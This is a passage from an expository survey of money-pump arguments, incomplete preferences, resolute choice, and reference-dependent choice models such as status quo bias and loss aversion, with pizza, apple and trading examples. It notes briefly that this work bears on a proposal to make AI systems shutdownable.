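In 2019 Wentworth thought there was nothing inherently wrong with an agent that keeps what it has when it can't compare it with the offer, but the AI researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) model such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. They argue that the members have a reason to give up their vetoes, and that the committee then acts like a single agent with one scale of value.

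They imagine that John and David share a pizza and will get a few chances to replace it with another, chosen at random. They switch only if both prefer the new one. Both like cheese least, at 0, and sausage most, at 4. They disagree about the rest:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. This is the single-sweetening case again, with anchovy as B. No single scale of value can represent their joint preferences by treating each gap as a tie. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy tied with pepperoni, mushroom would also tie with pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni.

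Before any offers arrive, the two could sign a contract in which John waives his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David waives his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. This gives them a complete joint ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If they start with mushroom and the offers come in the right order, they reach pepperoni, and each is better off by one unit.

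The contract can benefit both David and John even when no single series of trades leads all the way to pepperoni. In a constructed example, half the time they hold mushroom and get a single offer of anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and get a single offer of pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If both waive their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. Each accepts a loss of one unit in one situation for a gain of two in the other.

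The bargain can fail if the situations are not equally common. Suppose David and John hold mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy the rest. With the vetoes, David averages 2.5 and John 1.25. If both waive their vetoes, John's average doubles to 2.5, but David gives up anchovy for pepperoni so often that his average falls to 2.25, so he would not sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When John and David sign, they draw random numbers that determine whether each of them gives up his veto. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Let *m* be how often they hold mushroom when someone offers anchovy, and *n* how often they hold anchovy when someone offers pepperoni. If John waives with probability *p* and David with probability *q*, then the condition in this one-offer case is

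*m* · *p* = *n* · *q*.

If *m* is one quarter and *n* is three quarters, John can waive for certain and David can waive with probability one third. They still get anchovy three quarters of the time, but the remaining quarter of the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

The general argument works the same way. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers some option to another and can't rank a third option against either. Raising the chance of one waiver makes the third option more likely, and raising the chance of the other makes it less likely. Some combination of the two therefore leaves the third option as likely as before, while shifting probability from the worse of the other two options to the better. Preferences that are not strongly incomplete already fit a single scale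 of value, as long as the agent may keep its current option when two options tie. The preferences in Wentworth's original four-pizza example are of this kind, since pepperoni and mushroom can tie. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with them can do better by committing to a more complete set.

This conclusion matters to them because the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down. If such systems have a reason to complete their preferences, the proposal needs a way around the argument.

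### What the contract requires

The contract has to be binding because, although it improves both men's prospects when they sign, one of them will always want to cancel it after seeing the draw. In the case with unequal odds, the draw leaves David's veto in place two times out of three. The pair then always end up with anchovy, and John averages only 1, less than the 1.25 he had without a contract, so he would cancel if he could. When the draw makes David waive his veto, David averages 2.25 and would like to cancel too. Wentworth and Lorell also allow that bargaining could break down, since many contracts may be possible and the members may disagree about which to sign.

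They acknowledge that John and David are inconsistent, thinking ahead when they sign the contract but choosing myopically once the offers arrive. This makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets the preferences in advance. Otherwise John and David should also think ahead when they trade. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is valuable to John and David whether or not they like mushrooms. Its value falls as time runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract would then have to specify a policy that responds to time and information, which is more complicated than a fixed ranking.

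John and David must also agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David believes they will hold anchovy three quarters of the time, while John believes they will hold mushroom nine times in ten. David gains from the contract only if his chance of waiving is less than two thirds of John's, and John gains only if David's chance is more than 4.5 times his own. No pair of probabilities satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible, because people with different beliefs can usually find a bet they both want.

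Even with a successful contract, an agent can miss some gains. An agent that has settled on ranking B above A, and A+ above B, gets from A to A+. But if it starts with B, and someone offers A and then B+, it refuses A and misses B+. The contract improves on the vetoes, but the agent still judges one offer at a time. An agent that judges whole series of trades can avoid this waste without completing its preferences.

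### Do markets leave gains unclaimed?

Wentworth's main real-world example of a committee with vetoes was a financial market. Traders quickly exploit any way of pumping money out of a market, so few remain in a well-functioning one. Yet economists find that a market does not in general behave like one large trader with a single utility function, partly because its behavior depends on how wealth is distributed within it. In 2019, Wentworth took this as evidence that a system can be hard to exploit without maximizing anything.

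Soares objected that this model lets traders exchange goods but not make contracts. Suppose Ann and Ben can each veto any deal that affects them. One deal would bring Ann $100 and cost Ben $10, and another would cost Ann $10 and bring Ben $100. If they judge each deal separately, Ben vetoes the first and Ann vetoes the second. If they agree in advance to allow both deals, each gains $90. Competent traders who want money would find some such arrangement, and a market full of them would pass up no certain gains.

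Wentworth and Lorell use this to challenge economists who say that most real markets have no "representative agent", a single utility maximizer whose preferences summarize the market's. If those economists are right, members of the market could all gain from contracts that nobody has written yet. A third party could arrange these contracts and take a share of the gains, so the economists should be rich. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts with obvious benefits and marketing them.

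The work of arranging the contract could be what keeps the gains out of reach. Someone has to estimate how often each offer will arrive, persuade people with different beliefs to sign, and hold them to the agreement when the draw goes against them. If this costs more than the contract brings in, nobody has missed a gain. The habit of passing up joint gains can also last much longer than the habit of falling for money pumps. A trader who falls for a money pump loses money to a rival and may soon go out of business. When a market passes up a joint gain, everyone in it is a little poorer than they might have been, but no rival gets richer at their expense.

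## Sticking to a plan and remembering what was turned down

The contract between John and David works only because neither can back out once the offers arrive. Someone acting alone can try to get the same effect by settling on a plan beforehand and carrying it out. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book on dynamic choice.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks the professor to pay a fee to keep A before offering him B and then C. A resolute professor can refuse everything and leave with A and all his money. To choose a plan, he can use the earlier rule that discards only A−. That leaves three plans, ending in A, B and C, none of which costs him anything.

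Resolute choice can also recover a gain that foresight makes the professor miss. In Rabinowicz's centipede, a professor who looks ahead never starts the three swaps that would bring him A+, his old job with a small raise. But the rule for choosing plans now excludes A, because A+ beats A and everything that A beats. A resolute professor may therefore choose A+ and get it, though he has to accept three swaps in a row, each for a contract he likes less than the one he holds.

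Resolute choice means sticking to a plan made earlier, and it isn't obvious that people are psychologically able to do it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls this the fundamental problem with resolute choice. It models a person as a series of selves, one for each decision. Without cooperation, each self considers only what can still happen. The selves can cooperate by committing to rule out certain decisions, or by obeying earlier selves' recommendations, perhaps within limits. One modest aim of cooperating is never to pay a fee to return to a decision already faced. Even with a little cooperation, working backward from the final decision no longer determines what to do, because a choice may depend on what an earlier self wanted.

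### What could hold the professor to his plan

When the dean makes his third offer, the professor has A and prefers C, but is supposed to refuse. Gustafsson identifies six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument.

The simplest is that the professor acts against his preference. As before, Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to turn down what one prefers, all things considered. A defender can reply that the plan serves the professor's ends, since without it he would have paid for A, which he would rather have for free. Gustafsson allows that this may be a compelling reason to adopt the plan, but not to carry it out, because by the third offer the alternative to A is C, not A−. The defender can still insist that a good reason for adopting a plan is also a reason for each of its steps, but must then accept that someone can rationally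 refuse what they most want at the time, even when nothing stops them from taking it.

Perhaps adopting the plan changes the professor's preferences, so that he now likes A best and no offer tempts him. This concedes that he had to give up his cyclic preferences, and it also changes the decision problem. The original problem let him refuse the first offer, but it didn't include the option of refusing and changing his preferences. If we add that option, we can also attach a cost to it. Suppose the dean asks for $20, and changing his preferences would cost the professor the equivalent of $30. The professor then does better to pay the dean. Even so, being able to change his preferences puts a limit on his losses that he wouldn't otherwise have, because he would never pay the dean more than the change would cost him.

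A plan might instead remove the professor's ability to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible for ordinary plans, because people can usually break the plans they make. A binding contract with a third party would remove that ability, but signing one is again an extra option, and it may cost more than the dean's fee.

The professor might also value steadfastness. On one account, he has a second-order preference for keeping to his plans, which outweighs his ordinary preference for C. Gustafsson replies that if the professor cares about this, it belongs among his overall preferences, and the axioms apply to those. A more careful account therefore includes whether he kept to the plan in the final outcomes. At the third offer he chooses between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it", and he can prefer the first even though he otherwise prefers C to A. When the options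 are described this finely, his preferences may not be cyclic, and the dean may be unable to make the original series of offers.

Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake, and by the third offer the professor's reasons for adopting his plan no longer apply. Hating being pumped doesn't help him either, because once he can no longer have A for free, the lost chance is a sunk cost. Gustafsson extends this argument to the first offer, when the professor still has A. If the professor refused that offer, he could no longer be pumped, so his dislike of being pumped wouldn't stop him from taking B. He can predict this, so Gustafsson concludes that he should already treat A as lost.

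This objection is easier to resist than the one about acting against a preference. It restricts what a person may care about, whereas the axioms restrict only the structure of preferences, as Gustafsson acknowledges. A professor who takes pride in keeping to his plans seems no stranger than one who cares about prestige. But as Levy noted, there must be some limit on how finely outcomes are distinguished, or the ban on cyclic preferences would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, so the dispute is about whether rationality requires indifference to one's own past plans.

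The last account, the Conservative Approach, is less demanding. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else. This doesn't help the professor, who prefers C at the third offer. It is more useful to an agent with incomplete preferences, which can often keep to its plan by choosing one of two options it can't rank.

### Refusing anything worse than an option turned down

Thornley, whose shutdown proposal relies on incomplete preferences, suggests a policy under which the agent never chooses an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up its apple for an orange therefore won't trade the orange for the apple minus a penny.

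Thornley's policy resembles the broad stopping rule, which bars the professor from anything he likes less than something he has held, but it also counts options that the agent refused and never held. It can protect the professor in the Upfront Money Pump, where he would refuse B because he had turned down A−, and refuse C because he had turned down B. But he would act against a preference in refusing C. Thornley argues that this can't happen to an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what offers it will get, and can predict its own later choices.

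The proof starts with a small decision tree. The agent can take X, or go on to a choice between Y and Z.

1. Suppose the agent goes on. Because it can predict its later choice, it would do this only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X.
2. Suppose the policy then forces it to act against a preference. This means that the policy forbids one option, say Y, for being worse than X, and that the agent likes the other option, Z, even less than Y.
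3. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. So both options are worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning applies to decision trees with more endings. Thornley concludes that the policy protects against every money pump for incomplete preferences without requiring the agent to change its preferences or act against them.

Without the assumption about knowledge, the policy can forbid every available option. Suppose an agent swaps its apple for an orange and accidentally drops the orange in a river, and a trader then offers to sell the apple back for a penny. Having the apple minus a penny and having nothing are both worse than having the apple, so the policy, applied literally, forbids both, although buying the apple is clearly sensible. Thornley's assumptions exclude this case, on the grounds that a loss the agent couldn't foresee needn't reveal any defect in its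 preferences. The policy also requires memory, because an agent that has forgotten its apple can accept the apple minus a penny.

### Judging the whole series of trades

An agent that remembers what it turned down is protected from losses, but it can still miss a gain by refusing a trade that leads to it. Thornley's Caprice Rule prevents both problems by comparing whole series of trades. Like Wentworth's committees, the rule represents the agent's preferences with several scales of value. The agent rules out a series of trades if another available series ends with something that ranks at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the remaining series.

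John and David share a mushroom pizza. They know that someone will offer them anchovy for it and then, if they accept, pepperoni for the anchovy.

| Series of trades | Ending | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anchovy | Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Accept anchovy, refuse pepperoni | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept both | Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the Caprice Rule excludes refusing the anchovy. It allows them to keep the anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since David prefers one and John the other. If they kept their vetoes, they would be stuck with mushroom. If the second offer is instead a mushroom pizza with a slice missing, the rule excludes accepting both offers, so they end up with anchovy or a whole mushroom pizza. The rule lets them avoid the missed gain in the first case and the loss in the second without a contract.

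Wentworth objects that the agent has to know which trades will be available. When John and David are offered anchovy, they may not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley answers by treating accepting the anchovy as a lottery. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is 50 percent, and they plan to accept it, David averages 2.5 and John averages 2. David does better than with mushroom and John does no worse, so the rule still requires them to accept the anchovy. If the chance is only 40 percent, John's average falls to 1.8, and the rule lets them refuse. They may then miss a pepperoni offer that would have come later. Thornley compares missing a gain one couldn't foresee to not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win.

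This answer needs probabilities for later offers, which a simple habit of refusal does not. An agent that can't look ahead at all cannot use the rule. Suppose such an agent must choose between A and B, and half the time choosing B would later have brought A+, while the other half choosing A would have brought B+. If it picks A with probability *p*, the chance that it misses a sweetening is

½ · *p* + ½ · (1 − *p*) = ½,

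whatever *p* is. A fixed preference for A or for B would help only if one of these situations were more common than the other.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) defends Thornley's proposal against Wentworth and Lorell with a more formal rule. On Petersen's definitions, an agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it. It is opportunistic if it also avoids every sure loss and every missed sure gain that its preferences merely permit. The rule makes agents opportunistic even if their preferences are incomplete and not fully transitive.

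They do have to satisfy a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It forbids any cycle in which the agent ranks each option at least as high as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The coffee drinker who can taste only the difference between one lump and three violates it. An agent can satisfy it without ranking every pair that transitivity would require it to rank.

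Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives an example with three students whose marks are known only within a range:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

A teacher ranks Ann, Bob and Carol by their ranges of marks in maths and English, treating overlapping ranges as equal. Ann ranks above Bob because she is better at maths and their English marks overlap. Bob and Carol rank level because each is better than the other at one subject. The teacher leaves Ann and Carol unranked because their marks overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Suzumura consistency requires only that the teacher not rank Carol level with Ann or above her. Bradley argues that the teacher isn't being irrational.

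If the teacher has one prize to give, ruling out only students who rank below another student would leave both Ann and Carol. Bradley proposes a stricter rule, Strong Maximality, which also rules out anyone who ranks level with a student already ruled out, and repeats this until nobody else drops out. Bob is ruled out because he ranks below Ann, then Carol because she ranks level with Bob, so Ann gets the prize. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this rule always leaves at least one option exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

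Petersen adapts this to a series of choices. Under *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, an agent may follow a plan if the plan meets two conditions:

- It survives Strong Maximality among the plans that are still available.
- No other surviving plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the single-souring pump, the agent may initially plan to end up with the apple or the orange, but not the apple minus a penny, because the apple is better. Once it has the orange, it can't rank the orange against the apple minus a penny, so both pass the first condition. But only the orange was acceptable at the start, so the agent keeps it. The second condition only chooses among plans that pass the first, so it never makes the agent act against a preference. After the accident at the river, the agent sensibly buys back its apple, because having nothing fails the first condition.

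The proofs cover several ways of choosing. In this table, "safe" means the agent takes no foreseeable sure loss and misses no foreseeable sure gain.

| Way of choosing | No chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, using Strong Maximality | Safe from forcing pumps only | No result |
| Naive, using the dynamic rule | Safe | Safe if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
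| Sophisticated, using the dynamic rule | Safe | Safe without that restriction |
| Resolute | Safe by definition | Safe by definition |

Naive choice works here because the agent's judgments don't change. A plan it accepts at the start remains acceptable as it moves through the tree, and it would have accepted at the start any continuation it accepts later. The proofs for chance events also assume stable preferences.

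Sophisticated agents need an extra procedure because backward induction doesn't determine what to do when they can't rank two later options. Petersen uses a method from Rabinowicz that splits the problem into parts. The agent solves each part assuming it will take one of the unranked options, then compares the solutions. With Strong Maximality alone, this method doesn't guarantee safety, because backward induction compares options locally, and two options that are both acceptable as a pair may not both be acceptable in a larger set. For example, the orange and the apple minus a penny are both acceptable when they are the only options, but the apple minus a penny is not acceptable when the apple is also available. The dynamic rule restores the guarantee by taking earlier plans into account. It works even when someone predicts the agent's plan and sets the odds accordingly.

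Resolute agents are safe by definition, because they never carry out a plan that looked inferior earlier. Petersen, following the philosopher David Gauthier, describes them as willing to act against a preference if the plan calls for it. Agents with Suzumura consistent preferences don't need that willingness, since the dynamic rule already protects them.

These results hold for trees of any size, so long as the agent knows the tree or has probabilities for its branches. An agent can still regret keeping A if it wrongly believed that taking B would rule out further offers, and then learns that B would have led to A+. But an agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so completing the first agent's preferences wouldn't necessarily have helped.

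### A forcing pump for incomplete preferences

Gustafsson's answer to all these rules is the *Precaution Money Pump*. The agent has an apple and can't rank it against an orange, even with a penny or two added to either. A trader will make up to four offers, stopping once the agent accepts one. The agent knows all this in advance. As before, the table works backward from the last offer.

| Offer | Ending if it accepts | Possible endings if it refuses | Choice |
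|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: the orange for the apple and a penny | Orange, minus 1¢ | Apple | Either |
| Third: the orange for the apple | Orange | Apple; or orange, minus 1¢ | Accept |
| Second: keep the apple for two pennies | Apple, minus 2¢ | Orange | Either |
| First: keep the apple for one penny | Apple, minus 1¢ | Apple, minus 2¢; or orange | Accept |

The agent pays a penny for its own apple. The third and first rows depend on a principle of caution, under which the agent must accept an offer if refusing could leave it with a worse version of what is on offer and couldn't bring it anything it prefers. At the third offer, refusing could lead it to pay a penny for an orange it could have had for free. At the first, refusing could lead it to pay two pennies for the apple instead of one.

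Gustafsson derives this principle from the single-souring pump. Suppose an agent swaps its apple for an orange, and then the orange for the apple minus a penny. It has knowingly paid for something it could have kept for free, which is irrational. If its beliefs and preferences are in order, he argues, at least one of the two swaps must have been irrational. The second swap wasn't, because the agent doesn't prefer the orange to the apple minus a penny, and the original apple was no longer available. So the first swap was irrational. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, giving up the apple is irrational even if the agent then keeps the orange.

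The claim that the swap back can't be irrational relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. If Thornley's policy is a requirement of rationality, it is incompatible with this principle. An agent following the policy would refuse the fourth offer because it had already turned down the orange without a fee. Refusing the third offer would therefore carry no risk, and the agent would have no reason to pay at the first or second. Similarly, under Dynamic Strong Maximality, only the apple and the orange, each without a fee, are acceptable at the start, and the agent ends up with one of them.

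Gustafsson replies that nothing is wrong with paying a penny for the orange at the fourth offer. When the agent made its plan, it didn't prefer ending with the apple to ending with the orange minus a penny. It presumably rejected the orange minus a penny only because it could have had the orange for free. That reason no longer applies, because the free orange is no longer available. The agent may keep its apple if it likes, but rationality doesn't require this.

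However, a habit can protect an agent without being a requirement. An agent that is certain it will keep to its policy and never pay more than it has to seems to need no precaution. Gustafsson answers that his derivation makes no assumption about what the agent expects, so the principle applies to this agent too. His answer is consistent, but anyone who accepts his premises has to accept that an agent must pay a penny to avoid a mistake it is certain it won't make.

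Those who reject Decision-Tree Separability also have to accept something odd. Imagine two agents with the same preferences, each of whom has an apple and can trade it, plus a penny, for an orange. One has just turned down a free orange, and the other has just arrived. Those who reject separability hold that the newcomer may make the trade but that it would be irrational for the other agent to do so, even though both have the same two options and neither cares about the past for its own sake.

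Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps for incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones for cyclic preferences. One is that if a preferential gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives some small loss on the other. Another is the principle of caution, or the premises behind it. The Upfront Money Pump needs neither, and the professor can't escape it by rejecting Decision-Tree Separability as easily as an agent with gaps can escape its pump. That agent can use its past to choose between options it doesn't rank, whereas the professor has to act against his preference for C because of his past.

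## Choice models in which the current holding shapes the ranking

Economists have also modeled agents whose choices depend only on the menu of options and their current holding, which is always on the menu. These agents don't follow a plan or remember what they turned down. After a trade, the new holding becomes the input for the next choice. If the holding only removes options from consideration, nobody can pump the agent, but someone may be able to if it also changes how much gains and losses count.

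### One scale of value behind a filter

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, derive such a rule from conditions on what a person chooses. In words, following the restatement by Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, the conditions are:

- For any given holding, choices are consistent across menus. Someone who picks an option from a large menu also picks it from a smaller menu that contains it, and options that tie on one menu still tie on a larger one if either is chosen there.
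- Someone who would switch to an option would choose that option and nothing else if they already had it.
- A holding that the person would give up on every menu has no influence. They choose something they could also have chosen with nothing in hand.
- Suppose someone would give up their holding for one particular option on a small menu, and would choose that option from a larger menu with nothing in hand. Then they also choose it from the larger menu when they have the holding.

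With finitely many options, these conditions amount to a simple procedure. The person scores every option on several criteria and considers only those that score at least as high as their current holding on all of them. They then choose the one with the highest total score.

Suppose a tenant scores flats on space and location. Her own flat scores 5 and 5, a second flat 9 and 4, and a third 6 and 6. If she had no flat, she would take the second, which has the highest total. Starting from her own flat, she rules out the second because its location is worse, and she moves to the third. Each criterion acts like a committee member with a veto. The rule resembles inertia under incomplete preferences, but it also uses the total to choose among the options that no criterion vetoes.

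In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) weaken the second condition. They require only that holding an option never makes a person less likely to choose it over another. Someone who would give up x for y must also choose y over x when holding neither, and someone who would choose y over x when holding neither must keep y rather than trade it for x. Masatlioglu and Ok retain consistency for each holding and the irrelevance of very bad holdings, and add a continuity condition that matters only when there are infinitely many options.

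The irrelevance condition is the most debatable. It is plausible when someone whose default is homelessness chooses between job offers in Boston and San Diego, since homelessness is too bad to affect the choice. But if the default is a job in New York that the person would leave for either offer, the New York job might still make the Boston job look more attractive. In an experiment by Masatlioglu and Neslihan Uler, 75 to 85 percent of subjects satisfied the condition, depending on the treatment.

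The weaker conditions are equivalent to the following rule. There is a single utility function U, and each holding s has a set Q(s) of options that the person is willing to consider from there. From a menu S, the person chooses

the option in S ∩ Q(s) with the highest U.

The holding affects the filter Q but not the scale U, and this blocks money pumps:

1. The holding s is always in Q(s), so the person can always keep it. Whatever they choose therefore has at least as much utility as s.
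2. The chosen option becomes the new holding. The filter may change, but U does not, so utility can't fall at the next choice either.
3. Suppose a series of trades led from A to A−. Then U(A−) would be at least as high as U(A). But with nothing in hand the person prefers A to A−, so U(A) is higher than U(A−), a contradiction.

The argument covers trades the person is indifferent to as well as those they prefer, and it requires neither memory nor foresight. It assumes that their choices when they hold nothing fit a single scale, so it doesn't apply to the professor, whose preferences among the three contracts are cyclic.

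The filter itself does not provide the protection either. If Q(s) contains every option, the person is an ordinary utility maximizer and is just as safe. If Q(s) contains only s, the person refuses every offer. Between these extremes, narrowing the filter makes the person miss more gains, measured by U, without making them any safer. The tenant ends up with a flat with a total of 12 instead of one with a total of 13, even though no trader was trying to exploit her.

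In the later model, the order of the offers can affect which options someone overlooks. A tenant in the city might never consider moving straight to a farmhouse, but she might move to the suburbs and then to the farmhouse, with each move raising her utility. The 2005 model rules this out because it requires that anyone willing to make both moves also be willing to make the direct one.

*Rational Choice with Category Bias* (Maltz, 2014) adds a step for goods that come in categories. Someone who has a pen first finds the best pen on the menu, and that pen determines which other goods they consider. The best pen is at least as good as their own, and their final choice is at least as good as the best pen, so their utility still never falls. Maltz's experiments with chocolates, pens and umbrellas supported the prediction that status quo bias disappears when all the options belong to one category.

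What a person starts with can still affect what they end up with, even if they are safe from money pumps. Suppose someone has no preference between a mug and a chocolate bar when holding neither, but keeps whichever one they receive. They can't be pumped, but whoever hands out the gifts decides what they end up with. Apesteguia and Ballester show that without this dependence on the initial holding, the 2005 model reduces to ordinary choice from a single ranking.

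### When switching has a cost

A holding can also matter because changing it is costly. Guney and Richter (2018), in *Costly switching from a status quo*, model an agent that chooses the option with the highest utility after subtracting the cost of switching to it. The cost can depend on both the old option and the new one. The agent moves from s to t only if

U(t) − D(t, s) ≥ U(s),

where D(t, s) is the cost of the move. If costs are never negative, U(t) must be at least as high as U(s), so the argument against pumps works as before. It makes no difference whether the cost is a real expense, such as a removal van, or only a reluctance to change. Even if the agent really pays it, each move leaves the agent at least as well off after the cost.

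The sign of the switching cost matters. Suppose an agent values A and B equally but enjoys novelty, so each switch has a cost of −1. It would pay up to 1 to swap A for B, and up to 1 again to swap back. The agent is paying for the pleasure of switching, so whether it has lost anything depends on whether that pleasure counts as something it values.

Switching costs can also leave an agent with an inferior option indefinitely. Guney and Richter (2022), in *Games with switching costs and endogenous references*, give an example with three options worth 0, 2 and 4, in which every switch costs 3. An agent holding the worst option switches to the best one because it gains 4, but an agent holding the middle option keeps it because switching would gain only 2. The agent that started with the worst option therefore ends up with a better option than the other agent, although its gain after the switching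 cost is only 1.

### Loss aversion with a constant multiplier

In 1991 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a model in which a person's current holding changes the weight they give each good. The person measures gains and losses from a reference point, here the current holding, and gives a loss more weight than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. In the simplest version, the person adds up the weighted gains and losses across goods and accepts a trade if the total is positive.

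Suppose each unit of a good has a fixed positive value and losses count L times as much as gains, with L at least 1. If a trade brings goods worth G and costs goods worth K, the person accepts it only if

G ≥ L · K.

Since L is at least 1, G is then at least K, so no accepted trade lowers the plain sum of the values of the person's goods. That sum does not depend on the reference point, so this holds however often the reference point moves. A pump would leave the person with less of one good and no more of any other, which would lower the sum, so no pump exists.

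The constant multiplier does make people miss gains. Suppose a person values apples and pears at 1 each and counts losses double. A trader offers seven pears for four apples, then ten apples for seven pears. The person refuses the first trade because seven is less than twice four, and would refuse the second because ten is less than twice seven. Accepting both would have left the person with six more apples.

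### Eight trades with diminishing sensitivity

Tversky and Kahneman also assumed diminishing sensitivity, meaning each further unit of a gain or loss matters less than the one before. Combined with loss aversion, this can make a pump possible. Suppose a person has ten units of each of eight goods. For this person, gaining x units of a good adds √x to the value of a trade, and losing x units subtracts 2√x. A trader asks for 4 units of the first good and offers 0.36 units of each of the other seven.

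The felt gain is 7 × √0.36 = 4.2, and the felt loss is 2 × √4 = 4. The person accepts. The trader then asks for 4 units of the second good on the same terms, and continues until the person has given up each good once. Each good has gone down by 4 once and up by 0.36 seven times, a net change of

−4 + 7 × 0.36 = −1.48.

The person now has 8.52 units of everything. After five rounds, only 2.6 units of each good are left.

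The pump works only if the reference point moves to the new holding after every trade. Otherwise the earlier losses still count, and the second trade already looks bad.

| What the person evaluates | Felt gain | Felt loss |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | 4.2 | 4 |
| Second trade, counted from the new holding | 4.2 | 4 |
| First two trades together, counted from the original holding | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| All eight trades together, counted from the original holding | 0 | 19.5 |

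A person who still measured gains and losses from the original holding would stop after the first trade. When the reference point updates after each trade, the person no longer feels the last loss, and the trader can again offer several small gains in exchange for a large loss.

The square root (a power of 0.5) and the doubled losses (a multiple of 2) both fall within the ranges that Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden give in *Third-generation prospect theory*. They describe value functions in which a gain of x feels like x raised to some power, and a loss of x feels like a multiple of that. They give 0.5 to 1 as the typical range for the power and 1 to 2.5 as a reasonable range for the multiple.

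However, the trader needs enough goods. Suppose he takes *a* units of one good and gives *b* units of each of *n* others. The person accepts if *n*√*b* is more than *L*√*a*, and loses over a full round if *nb* is less than *a*. Both are possible only if *n* is greater than *L*². If losses count double (*L* = 2), five other goods are enough, and if *L* = 2.5, seven are. If the power is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the trader needs more than 32 other goods when *L* = 2. As the power approaches 1, the required number grows without limit, which fits the result that no pump exists in the linear case.

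Loss aversion still prevents the simplest pump. Schmidt and colleagues show that if losses count at least as much as gains, a person who accepts a swap never strictly wants to reverse it. When someone swaps back, the old gains become losses and the old losses become gains. If *G* is the sum of the felt gains in the original swap, and *K* is the felt loss before multiplying by *L*, the two swaps together have a felt value of

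(*G* − *LK*) + (*K* − *LG*) = (1 − *L*)(*G* + *K*),

which can't be positive. The eight-trade pump avoids this obstacle because it never reverses a single trade. It gets back to a uniformly smaller holding by a longer route.

The goods can also be sums of money that the person receives in different circumstances. Schmidt and colleagues compare lotteries outcome by outcome, so the eight goods could be payments on the eight faces of a fair die. If the person weights the faces by their actual probabilities, they accept each trade for the same reason as before. After eight trades, they receive $1.48 less whichever face comes up.

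Diminishing sensitivity can even work against status quo bias, making someone less inclined to keep a thing once they have it. In an example from Masatlioglu and Ok, losses count double, and money gains and losses are raised to the power of 0.8. Someone who starts with nothing chooses a mug and $100 over $103, because an extra $3 adds little to a gain of $100. Once they have the mug and the $100, they would trade the mug for $3, because the first dollars of a gain count the most.

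### Ruling out cycles by assumption

Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, found a cycle in Tversky and Kahneman's additive model with only two goods. In their example, the value function is steeper for small changes in the first good than in the second, and the person starts with one unit of the first good and three of the second.

| Trade | Felt gain | Felt loss |
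|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) for (2, 2) | 12 | 10 |
| (2, 2) for (3, 1) | 12 | 10 |
| (3, 1) for (1, 3) | 17 | 14 |

Every trade looks worthwhile, and the third brings the person back to the start. A trader could charge a little each time.

Their own theory lets preferences vary with the reference point in a more general way than a filter allows. From any one reference point, preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and more of a good is always better. A separate assumption links the reference points: if a series of willing exchanges leads from x to y, with the reference point moving each time, then someone who holds y does not strictly prefer x. This excludes money pumps directly, because a person who had traded from A to A− would still strictly prefer A, which contains more.

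Masatlioglu and Ok derive the absence of cycles from other conditions on choice, whereas Munro and Sugden assume it. Munro and Sugden argue that their assumption extends a standard one in consumer theory, which already excludes cycles of choice, and that people who trade in markets could be expected to learn not to have preferences that others can exploit. They add that if cycles were common, goods would keep circulating, limited only by the costs of trading, and that they know of no evidence of such cycles.

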